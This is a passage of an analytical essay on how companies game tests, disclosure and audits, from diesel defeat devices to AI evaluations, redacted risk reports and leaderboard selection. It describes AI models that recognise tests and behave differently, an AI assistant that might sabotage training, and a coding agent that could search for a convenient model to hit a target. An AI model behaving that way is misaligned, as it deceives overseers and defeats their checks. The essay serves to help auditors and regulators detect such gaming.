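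Most of the allegations failed under that definition. The judge, Sara Cockerill, found against a coolant-temperature function in some Mercedes cars, which the company removed in a December 2015 update, and against a fuel-injection strategy in some older Peugeot-Citroën models. She was not persuaded, though, that the Mercedes function had made the emission controls less effective, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). The ruling also applies to roughly 800,000 claims against other carmakers.

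The claimants' lawyers at Leigh Day (2026) object that the judge declined to follow several key decisions of the EU's highest court, so the same software may be legal in Britain and illegal in much of Europe. The High Court acknowledged that under a broader definition it would have found defeat devices in cars from every lead manufacturer, although most of the allegations would still have failed. Some would have failed for lack of proof, because a desk study of the software usually can't establish how much extra a car emits, and the judge found that no method of isolating one setting's effect was entirely satisfactory.

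Legal costs and compensation are still in dispute. After the judgment, the carmakers asked for more than £120 million in interim legal costs, according to Law360's *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win*. According to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*, Mercedes has argued that its customers suffered no loss and that it owes them nothing.

Defining a defeat device by its purpose works well for punishing people like Volkswagen's supervisors, one of whom in effect told his engineers in 2006 not to get caught. It is much less useful for keeping the air clean, because a car that pollutes heavily due to a disclosed engine-protection setting does just as much harm as one whose maker cheated.

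### Who gains when official fuel figures are wrong

Carmakers have also gamed official figures for carbon emissions, which track fuel use. The EU sets targets based on these figures, and buyers use them to estimate running costs. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who benefits when firms game corrective policies?*, documented large increases in the gaming of European ratings, meaning that official figures improved without a matching improvement on the road. They concluded that buyers benefited from the gaming, even those who were fooled by it.

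In a made-up example, a strict target forces a carmaker to add technology that costs €1,500 per car and saves the driver €1,000 in fuel. The carmaker could instead spend €100 on improving only the rating. If competition passes the difference on to buyers, the gamed car sells for €1,400 less and uses €1,000 more fuel, so its owner comes out €400 ahead. However, some people will buy the wrong car because they trusted the rating. In a research brief with the same title, Reynaert and Sallee report that for a significant range of assumptions the effect of these mistaken choices is about a tenth the size of the price effect.

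The result comes from simulations and depends on savings reaching buyers through lower prices. It also covers only buyers. In the example, the extra fuel still adds carbon to the air, which the target was meant to prevent. Customers who benefit from a gamed certificate have little reason to complain, so a regulator that relies on complaints may take a long time to discover the gaming.

Reynaert and Sallee also find that a policy of this kind roughly triples a single firm's gain from gaming when its competitors stay honest. A strict target thus adds to the competitive pressure on honest firms.

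### Moving the test onto the road

European officials knew about the gap years before the Volkswagen scandal. Thompson and colleagues cite work in which the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, found diesel cars emitting four to seven times the nitrogen oxide limit on certain road routes. By October 2014 a Commission working group was already preparing to add road tests to the approval process. Members of that group supplied much of the data for ICCT (2014), a study of 15 diesel cars over 97 trips and 6,400 kilometers.

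The United States responded more quickly and simply. A week after its notice to Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it was adding tests to look for defeat devices and would no longer rely on laboratory tests alone, according to NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015). ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) gives outsiders a seven-step method for detecting suspicious changes in a car's behavior by testing the vehicle, without reading its code, and applies the method to two Mercedes C-Class cars.

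From 2017 the EU required new models to pass an emissions test on public roads, with portable instruments like those used in California. The route and traffic vary, so a carmaker can't store the speed schedule in advance. The rules still limit conditions such as temperature and altitude. Diesels approved under these rules emit far less nitrogen oxide on the road than earlier diesels.

For fuel use and carbon, the EU kept a laboratory test but replaced the old driving schedule with a longer and more demanding one. This led to a new kind of gaming, in which manufacturers overstated their emissions. The EU had decided to set its carbon targets for 2025 and 2030 as percentage cuts from a starting level measured on the new test, so a higher starting level would make a manufacturer's later targets easier to meet. In 2018 the Joint Research Centre reported that manufacturers were declaring higher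 emissions than the tests measured, and that some test cars seemed to have been set up to do badly, for example with a drained battery. The EU responded by basing the starting level on measured values instead of declared ones.

The EU has also required new cars to carry a meter that records the fuel they burn. Regulators can compare these readings with official figures across whole fleets, and an engineer could fool them only by falsifying the car's record of its everyday use. The readings show a large gap for plug-in hybrids, which run on either a battery or fuel. Their official carbon figure assumes that owners do much of their driving on electricity, but many owners seldom charge the battery, and on the road these cars emit several times the official amount. The gap arises without any software that detects the test, because the generous assumption is part of the test itself. Manufacturers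 who build to it are complying with the law. The EU has begun to make the assumption less generous.

### What carries over to AI

Most of the conditions that made Volkswagen's device easy to build also apply to AI models. Many safety tests for these models use published questions, which are as predictable as a driving schedule. The product is software, so the developer can change its behavior without new parts and update every copy at once. The developer would need only a short program to send anything that resembles a known test to a more cautious version of the model. A model may even learn to recognize tests without anyone writing such a program, in which case a prosecutor would find no instruction to engineers.

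The method researchers used to catch Volkswagen is harder to apply to AI. Nitrogen oxide emissions are a physical quantity with an agreed unit, so anyone with the right instrument can measure them. A university did so for about $69,000 without asking the manufacturer's permission. No instrument measures how much a model would help someone build a weapon, and two competent auditors may disagree about whether a given answer is dangerous. The researchers also had the cars, whereas most leading AI models run on the developer's computers, where the developer can see who is asking and what they ask.

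Finally, road driving gave the testers a standard of normal use that nobody seriously disputed, though lawyers later argued over its exact limits. By contrast, people use a general-purpose AI model for everything from homework to hacking, and the uses that matter most for safety are rare. An auditor who sampled ordinary conversations, the closest equivalent to driving through Los Angeles, could easily miss all of them.

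## Partial disclosure

The researchers who caught Volkswagen could measure exhaust without the company's help, but someone judging an AI model usually depends on what its developer chooses to publish. Economists have long argued that this dependence should do little harm, because a company that withholds information will look as if it has something to hide.

### Why silence should be bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made the argument in 1981. Suppose AI models come in three equally common qualities, worth 90, 50 and 40 to a customer. Each developer knows the quality of its own model and can prove it at no cost. A developer can also stay silent, but it can't lie.

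If every developer stayed silent, customers would pay the average, 60. The developer of the best model would therefore publish its proof and collect 90. The models still without proof are worth 50 and 40, so customers would pay only 45 for either. The developer of the middling model would then publish too, to collect 50. Only the worst model would still lack proof, so customers would pay 40 for it. They would then know the quality of all three models, even though one developer published nothing.

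The argument assumes customers know that every developer has the proof, but with AI they often don't. Suppose half of all developers, good and bad alike, never ran the relevant test and so have nothing to publish. Their models are worth 60 on average. Customers can't tell these developers from ones hiding a result, so they value a silent developer's model at 54. A developer that knows its model is worth 40 or 50 therefore stays silent. The developer with the model worth 50 hides its result whenever more than a quarter of developers have none, and the one with the model worth 40 hides it however rare untested models are.

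Publishing can also do harm. Details of how a model did on a biological-weapons test could help an attacker, and details of its training could help a competitor. Suppose every developer has run the test but publishing costs 10. The best developer still publishes and keeps 80. The middling one would keep 40 by publishing but gets 45 by staying silent, so it stays silent, and customers can no longer tell its model from the worst. The middling developer has a respectable reason for its silence, and sometimes the public is better off for it.

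Finally, readers have to be suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and earned more if a second player guessed high. Players with low numbers often said nothing, and the guessers overestimated the numbers they didn't see. The guessers improved when they were told the true number after each round, but readers of AI reports seldom learn what was withheld.

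### Leaving out and redacting

An omission is hard to notice because nothing marks the gap. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that described a large speed-up in its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed more uncertainty. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, read the private version and calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

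The public sentence was defensible, but it made the margin look more comfortable to readers than it did to the company. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on non-public material, judged that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

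A redaction at least shows readers that something is missing, and an auditor who has seen the full text can tell them how much it matters. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, did this for METR in October. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, mainly because the models were not capable enough. However, examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the review therefore knew at least in which direction to adjust for the evidence they had not seen.

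Readers could do much less with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared in November. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The central benchmark analysis was published, but Brinsa reports that its estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on how hard the tasks are assumed to be. METR told readers that they would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

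Anthropic justified the redactions by saying the information was confidential and could accelerate other AI developers. It had already explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it planned to give evaluators deep access and let them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked for the full report, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide it and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

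If the redacted pages explain how to speed up AI research, publishing them could accelerate a dangerous race, which is a serious reason to withhold them. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason.

Outsiders can't easily treat these redactions as bad news, because it isn't clear which result would have been bad for Anthropic. A high rate of acceleration would alarm regulators but might please investors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) took METR to be hinting that the redacted case for acceleration was stronger than the public one. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A cautious reader should probably leave the estimate of two unchanged.

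### Reporting the best run

Test results also vary between runs, so a developer can choose which ones to report. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of passing a safety test on any one attempt. If the developer runs the test ten times, the chance of at least one pass is 97 percent. The developer can then publish a real pass and leave out the failures. On a test of dangerous abilities, the model looks safest in the run where it did worst.

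Some companies have privately tested several versions of a model on a public leaderboard and disclosed only the best. An auditor who has only the published report can't detect this, but one who also has the developer's computing logs can count the attempts. An auditor who runs the test independently doesn't need to count them.

### The search behind the chosen model

*Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) studies a subtler kind of selection. Two prediction models can be equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose a rejected loan applicant challenges a lender's decision. The lender could search for another model that is just as accurate and also rejects this applicant, then present it as the obvious choice. The lender could truthfully disclose everything about that model except the reason for choosing it.

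They tested the idea on four standard datasets: about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit, 5,278 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, and 1,000 loan applicants at a German bank. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. Lower is better. A model counted as equally good if

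L ≤ (1 + ε)L*

Here L is the model's score, L* is the score of the reference model a good-faith analyst would have picked, and ε is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1 percent and a reference score of 0.200, any model scoring 0.202 or less qualifies.

Chou and colleagues call the choice among such models "soft manipulation". They trained more than 2,000 candidates for each dataset and counted the people for whom at least one qualifying model reversed the reference model's decision.

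| Dataset | Tolerance 0.1% | Tolerance 1% | Tolerance 1%, extra checks | Tolerance 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 0% | 12.8% | 9.3% | 61.9% |
| Defendants | 25.4% | 38.4% | 22.9% | 75.8% |
| Census incomes | 1.7% | 4.6% | 3.4% | 18.3% |
| German loans | 41.5% | 48.5% | 35.0% | 68.5% |

The extra checks included further measures of accuracy and an impact ratio, which divides the rate of favorable decisions for the least-favored group by the rate for the most-favored group. These checks made manipulation harder but didn't prevent it. The German figures come from only 200 people. More importantly, each percentage counts people whose decisions could be reversed one at a time, perhaps with a different model for each person. No single model reversed all of them, so the danger is greatest when a company is defending one decision against one person.

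Hard manipulation means editing the parameters of a finished model. Chou and colleagues proved that in a sufficiently flexible model, an edit can change one person's prediction without changing any other scored prediction. On the four datasets, they could reverse the decision for every person in the validation data except one while staying within the 1 percent tolerance. An auditor who tests such a model with thousands of other cases will not detect the edit.

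Selection can also shift an overall estimate. Chou and colleagues used California wildfire records from 2003 to 2020 to estimate the share of the risk of extreme fire growth due to climate change. Their reference model gave an estimate of 0.32. Other models within the 1 percent tolerance gave estimates from −0.11 to 0.48, and those that also passed the extra checks gave 0.01 to 0.32. An oil company facing a damages claim could have cut its apparent responsibility almost to zero by choosing a model that looked as good as any other.

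What an auditor can detect depends on what the company has to hand over. Each row below includes everything in the rows above it. In black-box testing, the auditor can send inputs and see outputs but nothing else.

| What the auditor receives | Edited model | Model picked from many |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Undetected | Undetected |
| Black-box testing | Undetected | Undetected |
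| Training data and code | Detected | Undetected |
| A search plan registered in advance | Detected | Detected |

An auditor can detect an edited model by running the training code, which produces the unedited original. If the company instead trained thousands of models and picked one, running the code produces exactly the model it disclosed. To detect the selection, the auditor would have to know about the models the company dropped. The table is based on the assumption that companies will be vague but won't lie outright, since a false statement can bring penalties.

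Chou and colleagues also examined 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, in fields from insurance to bail decisions. Every field required some documentation. In most, a regulator or court could ask for data or code, but none required companies to register a plan in advance.

The paper shows that this kind of manipulation is possible, but nobody knows how often it happens. Its experiments used tables of data, and large language models may behave differently. The paper also points out that the manipulation needs no bad intent. A company could tell an AI coding agent to improve some figure, and the agent could search for a convenient model without anyone noticing.

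### When a law or an index asks for disclosure

Legislators can try to fix the problem by making disclosure compulsory. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a summary of their bias audit and to notify applicants that the tools are in use. Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024). They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

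The other employers may have complied with the law, which applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment and lets employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer that published no report may not use such a tool, may consider its tool exempt, or may have seen the results and chosen not to publish them. Applicants can't tell which is true, so an employer loses little by not publishing a report.

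Some of the nondisclosure was probably unlawful, though. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law. The city's enforcement agency had looked at 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, but the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency relied mostly on complaints, and rejected applicants who never learn that software screened them don't know to complain.

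The Foundation Model Transparency Index puts pressure on AI developers to disclose more, without any legal requirement. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score leading developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average was 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024, but the researchers had added new companies and changed some of the questions, so the fall doesn't show that each company became more secretive. The range of scores is more informative, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. If customers treated silence as bad news, a company would find it hard to keep scoring as low as 14. A high score doesn't mean a model is safe, since developers earn points for describing a practice whether or not it is a good one.

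### Making the gaps visible

If readers learn nothing from silence because they don't know what evidence exists, one remedy is to tell them what evidence there should be. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel et al., 2025) proposes a standard list of contextual information for reports on AI evaluations. It covers who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Auditors would also have to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. Readers who know the list could then see if an auditor had left out the funding.

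Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from developers and outside evaluators, published between 2023 and 2025, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what had been evaluated, but only 0.35 for the auditors' access and resources and 0.15 for how the auditors were selected and paid. Only 3 of the 20 described the auditors' backgrounds. The scores measure openness rather than quality, so a report that stated and justified its lack of review would get a 2 for review. Likewise, an auditor could complete the whole card after a weak audit, but readers would be better able to notice the weakness.

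Pre-registration makes unreported runs and discarded models visible. Before testing begins, the developer files a plan stating which tests it will run, how many times, and how it will choose the model or result it reports. Chou and colleagues recommend pre-registration for one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in court, where it would add little burden. Drug companies already register their statistical analyses before clinical trials.

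It suits a constantly changing product less well, because the developer may not foresee what it will want to build. Chou and colleagues recommend that companies keep dated versions of such products, so that a court judging a disputed decision can examine the model that made it. If the training data must stay secret, a zero-knowledge proof could show that a model came from a given training run without revealing anything else about the data, but it would not rule out that the developer picked the model from many.

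Someone also has to compare the plan with the report. *COMPare* (Goldacre et al., 2019) did this for 67 medical trials in five leading journals and found that 58 had misreported their outcomes, even though doctors had been registering trials for years by then and the journals had promised to enforce the rules.

The obvious remedy for redactions is a statement from the auditor. METR's agreement with Anthropic for the November assessment let METR disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the hidden material. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. In a March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had sorted five redactions by the company's stated reason and considered whether they were material. The Illinois act will require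 developers to describe what they redact, but an auditor has less reason than the developer to understate the importance of what is missing. An auditor's statement is most useful when it also discloses whether the hidden material reflects well or badly on the developer. The October review did this when it reported that the hidden examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker.

Such a statement is only as reliable as the auditor who makes it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that outside scientists can tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that this has limits. When METR investigated a security incident at the AI platform Hugging Face, it described its methods publicly but did not publish its prompts or code.

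Even if publication would do harm, a public body could examine the evidence in private. Byrne (2026) chairs the House of Commons committee that Anthropic turned down. He replied on December 4 that commercial sensitivity may justify withholding the unredacted report from the public but doesn't prevent the company from sharing it with the committee in confidence. He gave Anthropic until December 11 to provide a copy.

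## Audits of a component

An honest audit, published in full, can still mislead readers if the auditor examined only one part of what the company runs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an abstraction error, which means reaching a wrong conclusion by judging the whole from a part or a simplified picture. The finding about the part may still be true. The paper adds that auditors easily end up examining whatever is most legible instead of whatever is most risky. A developer that wants a good report can therefore open its safest product to inspection and say little about the others.

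### The layers of an AI product

A chatbot consists of a model and several layers around it. For each part, the table gives a made-up example of a risk that an auditor who checked only the other parts would miss.

| Layer | What it is | A risk that other audits would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network that produces the answers | It can explain how to make a nerve agent. Filters block those answers, but a thief who copies the model gets it without the filters. |
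| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation | A customer's prompt states that all users are doctors, so the model gives teenagers advice meant for doctors. |
| Filters | Separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers | They catch a request in English but miss the same request in Swahili. |
| Tools | Programs the model can operate, such as email or file storage | An error that would only have produced a wrong sentence in a chat deletes a customer's files. |
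| Deployment | Which users get which version, with which settings | At busy times the service sends some users to a smaller model with weaker safeguards. |
| Company procedures | How staff approve releases and respond to problems | The safety team finds a serious flaw but has no power to delay the launch. |

Checking every layer separately can miss dangers that arise only from the combination. A user could ask for half of a hacking program in one conversation and the other half in another, and each answer would look harmless. Brundage and colleagues also point out that a model may refuse harmful requests in a chat but still do harm once other software links many of its steps together.

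An audit that misses a small share of requests can greatly understate the risk. Suppose the filters on a public chatbot stop 99 percent of dangerous requests and the model answers the rest. The developer also sells unfiltered access to a few business customers, and 5 percent of all dangerous requests arrive that way. About 6 percent of dangerous requests then succeed, six times the rate an audit of the chatbot would find. In practice, the rate would probably be higher, because people who want dangerous answers would look for the unfiltered route.

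Models used only by a company's own staff are the hardest for outsiders to notice. Brundage and colleagues observe that internal tools can have broader permissions than the public product, and that a model can cause harm without going on sale. An AI research assistant with access to the company's code, for example, might sabotage the training of the next model, and an auditor of the public products would have no reason to look at it. Similarly, a developer may guard its public service well but leave its stored model weights exposed. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

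Brundage and colleagues therefore argue that auditors should judge the company as a whole. They want a lead auditor to combine evidence about models and systems, computing hardware and its use, and governance. Each kind of evidence helps to check the others. Records of computing use can reveal a training run that nobody mentioned, and interviews about who wrote a safety document, and under what pressure, help the auditor decide how far to trust it. Brundage and colleagues concede that such an audit is hard to carry out. Several of them work for organizations that evaluate AI models, which gives them a professional interest in broad audits.

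### What HireVue said about its audit

HireVue sells software that employers use to interview job applicants by video. In April and May 2020 it had one use of that software audited by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, author of *Weapons of Math Destruction*. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers "pre-built assessments" for hiring people early in their careers. The software analyzed recorded answers and performance in games, then scored each candidate in eight areas, such as communication and adaptability. The highest-ranked candidates advanced to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest.

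ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, an AI fairness researcher, and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It also reviewed HireVue's documents on building and testing its models. ORCAA concluded that the models accurately predicted the scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given. It also found that HireVue's process kept assessments within the main US legal standard on race, ethnicity, gender and age. A common test of that standard is the four-fifths rule, which calls for an impact ratio of at least 80 percent between the lowest- and highest-scoring groups.

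ORCAA acknowledged that its audit had not covered HireVue's custom assessments, which predict outcomes a client chooses, such as sales or performance reviews. It warned that the case it had audited was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. It also acknowledged that it had relied on HireVue's own account of whether the company had made the planned improvements.

In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, Alex Engler calls ORCAA's audit of HireVue "highly limited" because ORCAA neither analyzed the company's data independently nor evaluated its models directly. He adds that the audit left out the types of models most likely to produce biased results. For instance, a model trained on past performance reviews can treat the effects of a biased workplace as differences in ability.

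HireVue (2021) announced the results in a January press release that included none of ORCAA's caveats. It described the audited assessment as "a representative use case", the opposite of ORCAA's warning. ORCAA had written that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", meaning the pre-built ones. When HireVue quoted this, it replaced "the" with its own name in brackets, so the sentence seemed to cover everything it sold. The release mentioned early-career hiring and linked to the report, but Engler says HireVue put the report behind a nondisclosure agreement. He concludes that the company misrepresented the audit.

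The audit still led HireVue to fix a disparity. Its software had been setting aside about 5 percent of videos for human review because they contained too little to score, and an analysis prompted by the audit found that it did so more often for some ethnic groups. Very short answers were a main cause, and HireVue closed the gap by scoring them automatically. The unaudited scoring also reached fewer people than HireVue's size might suggest, because only about 20 percent of its customers used the predictive feature at the time, according to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021).

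ORCAA also listed HireVue's study of accents as "in progress" and noted that the company often lacked data on disability. In March 2025 a deaf, Native American employee of the software company Intuit alleged that HireVue's interview tool had failed to transcribe her speech accurately and that she had lost a promotion as a result, according to Bloomberg Government's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025). The allegation doesn't show that ORCAA's finding was wrong, but an employer who had read only the press release would not have known that the audit left this risk unresolved.

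### Breast implants, an airliner and a nuclear program

Older industries have made the same mistake with far worse results. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants in Europe with certificates from TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company that had approved PIP's quality system and the implants' design file. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) states that the company never tested the implants themselves and that European rules did not require it to. From October 2002, PIP filled many of the implants with an unapproved silicone gel. TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP's premises 13 times between 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP la Cour de cassation ordonne un nouveau procès*. French health inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010.

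The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, recounts in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) that PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year. PIP had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database but had not added fake purchases of the approved gel. An auditor who compared PIP's gel purchase records with the number of implants it made would have seen that something was wrong.

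The court upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had neglected its duties. German courts have consistently reached the opposite conclusion. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, held in *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) that such a certifier has no general duty to examine devices or business records unless there is evidence of a problem. A certifier that examines neither may not find that evidence.

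PIP complicates the case for auditing whole organizations, because TÜV Rheinland examined the organization's procedures but did not test the product. The Illinois audit could fail in the same way, since the auditor must check the developer's controls but need not run the model. Testing only the product can also miss problems. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) notes that an attacker can tamper with training data in ways that are imperceptible in the finished model. An auditor therefore needs to examine both the organization's procedures and the product.

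Boeing's description of one 737 MAX subsystem did not fully reflect what the subsystem could do. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that could push the airplane's nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing designed it for certain high-speed turns, then modified it to work at low speeds as well. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team drawn from US agencies and nine other aviation authorities, describes MCAS as evolving from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive". According to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*, the description Boeing gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacked full details of when MCAS activated and how far it could push the nose down. Two of the airplanes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019,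 killing 346 people.

The MAX was legally an update of an airplane that the FAA first certified in 1967. The rules therefore required Boeing to show that the changed parts, and the parts they affected, met the standards, but not to analyze every interaction across the whole airplane. The review team found that this approach worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, which nevertheless led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. Boeing may have contributed to the misunderstanding deliberately, since DeFazio and Larsen, two leaders of the House transportation committee, cited evidence of a plan within the company to play down the importance of MCAS to outsiders.

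In Iraq, inspectors saw only what the government declared. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it in order. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret program to enrich uranium for weapons, parts of it in undeclared buildings at a site they had been visiting. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its board approved in 1997. The protocol binds only countries that accept it. Those countries declare much more of their nuclear activity, and inspectors can visit other locations at short notice and take environmental samples.

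An AI auditor who receives a list of models from the developer is in much the same position as those inspectors. One remedy, similar to the comparison that would have exposed PIP, is to compare the computing the developer's chips could have done with the computing it declares. If the chips could have done 100 units in a year, and the declared training runs, experiments and customer traffic account for only 70, the auditor should ask what happened to the other 30. Some of the gap may be due to idle time or poor record-keeping, but some of the computing may have been used for a model that isn't on the list.

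### Certificates that outlive the version tested

Even an audit of the whole company describes it only as it was on certain dates. Brundage and colleagues expect some conclusions about AI systems to become misleading within days or weeks. A developer can alter the risk without changing the model, by adding a tool or loosening a filter.

Manheim and colleagues recount that, early on, OpenAI took less than a year to replace ChatGPT's underlying model, enable it to read images and connect it to an image generator. They judge that an audit standard suited to the original release would have been completely insufficient by the end of 2023. Outsiders can also make a certificate out of date. In early 2023 programmers released AutoGPT, which used several copies of a language model to carry out plans with many steps, a use that earlier evaluations of the model had not anticipated.

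Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way users reach the system. If any condition changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed it. They acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the size of the change. Suppose a regulator requires a new audit whenever an update raises the rate of dangerous answers by more than 20 percent over the previous version. A developer could release ten updates that each raise it by 10 percent. The rate would then be 2.6 times the original, but no update would have triggered an audit. The 737 MAX reviewers identified this problem of cumulative effects. If the regulator instead compared each version with the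 one the auditor tested, the second update would require a new audit.

A full audit after every update would be expensive and could delay urgent security fixes. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the schedule to how fast each thing changes. Auditors would review governance once or twice a year, examine major releases and serious incidents as they occur, and use automated monitoring for everyday changes in behavior. This schedule depends on the company not secretly substituting another model, and auditors need technical proof to rule that out.

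### When a narrow audit is good enough

Narrow audits have advantages. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit of one system lasting weeks or a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000, while continuous access to a whole company could cost several million dollars a year. A security specialist who spends three months on whether thieves could copy a model's weights will probably learn more about that question than a generalist who covers everything. The specialist's answer is also easier for someone else to check. A narrow audit doesn't have to mislead anyone if the auditor states its scope honestly.

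Brundage and colleagues accept much of this. They allow individual audits to focus on one area if the audits together cover the company and their conclusions make clear how each part relates to the whole. The disagreement is about whether readers will see an audit's limits. ORCAA stated its exclusions in the first two pages of its report, but HireVue left them out of the press release that most people would have read.

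A law can also defeat the purpose of an audit by setting a narrow scope. Bogen and colleagues say in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that New York City's audit requirement for hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

Random sampling is a useful compromise between examining one product and examining them all. Engler contrasts ORCAA's work with Northeastern University researchers' audit of Pymetrics, another hiring-software company. The researchers examined seven models, some chosen at random from recent clients, and had access to the source code and data. They didn't tell Pymetrics in advance what the examination would involve.

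Suppose a company has 100 models and 10 of them are biased. A random sample of 7 would include at least one biased model 53 percent of the time, and a sample of 20 would about 90 percent of the time. If the company chooses the models, even a sample of 90 might include no biased ones. Engler also suggests sampling separately from each type of model, so that the audit doesn't miss a rare but risky type by chance.

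A reader can judge a narrow audit only if its scope statement includes at least the following:

- the exact model version, system prompt, filters, tools and settings, and the dates of the tests
- the risks the auditor examined
- the company's other systems, including internal ones, that the auditor left out, and whether the reason was cost, irrelevance or a refusal of access
- who chose the system or sample, and how
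- which of the company's statements the auditor accepted without checking
- which changes would make the finding invalid

The most important limits also belong in the same sentence as the finding, where a company can't drop them without visibly cutting the quotation. ORCAA could have written that, according to documents it reviewed in spring 2020, HireVue's pre-built assessments for early-career hiring met the legal standard on race, ethnicity, gender and age, and that ORCAA had not examined the custom assessments. It would have been much harder for HireVue to turn that sentence into a claim about all its products.

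## Behavior tuned to the test

An auditor who examines every product a company runs still sees only how those products behave in the situations the auditor tries. A developer can train a model for those situations, or release whichever version does best in them. A company can also fix problems only in the one place where it expects examiners to look. A model may also start to behave differently during tests without the developer intending it.

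### Choosing and training a model for a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about two million of these comparisons and found that a few developers had tested many unreleased versions of their models on the site and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before releasing Llama 4.

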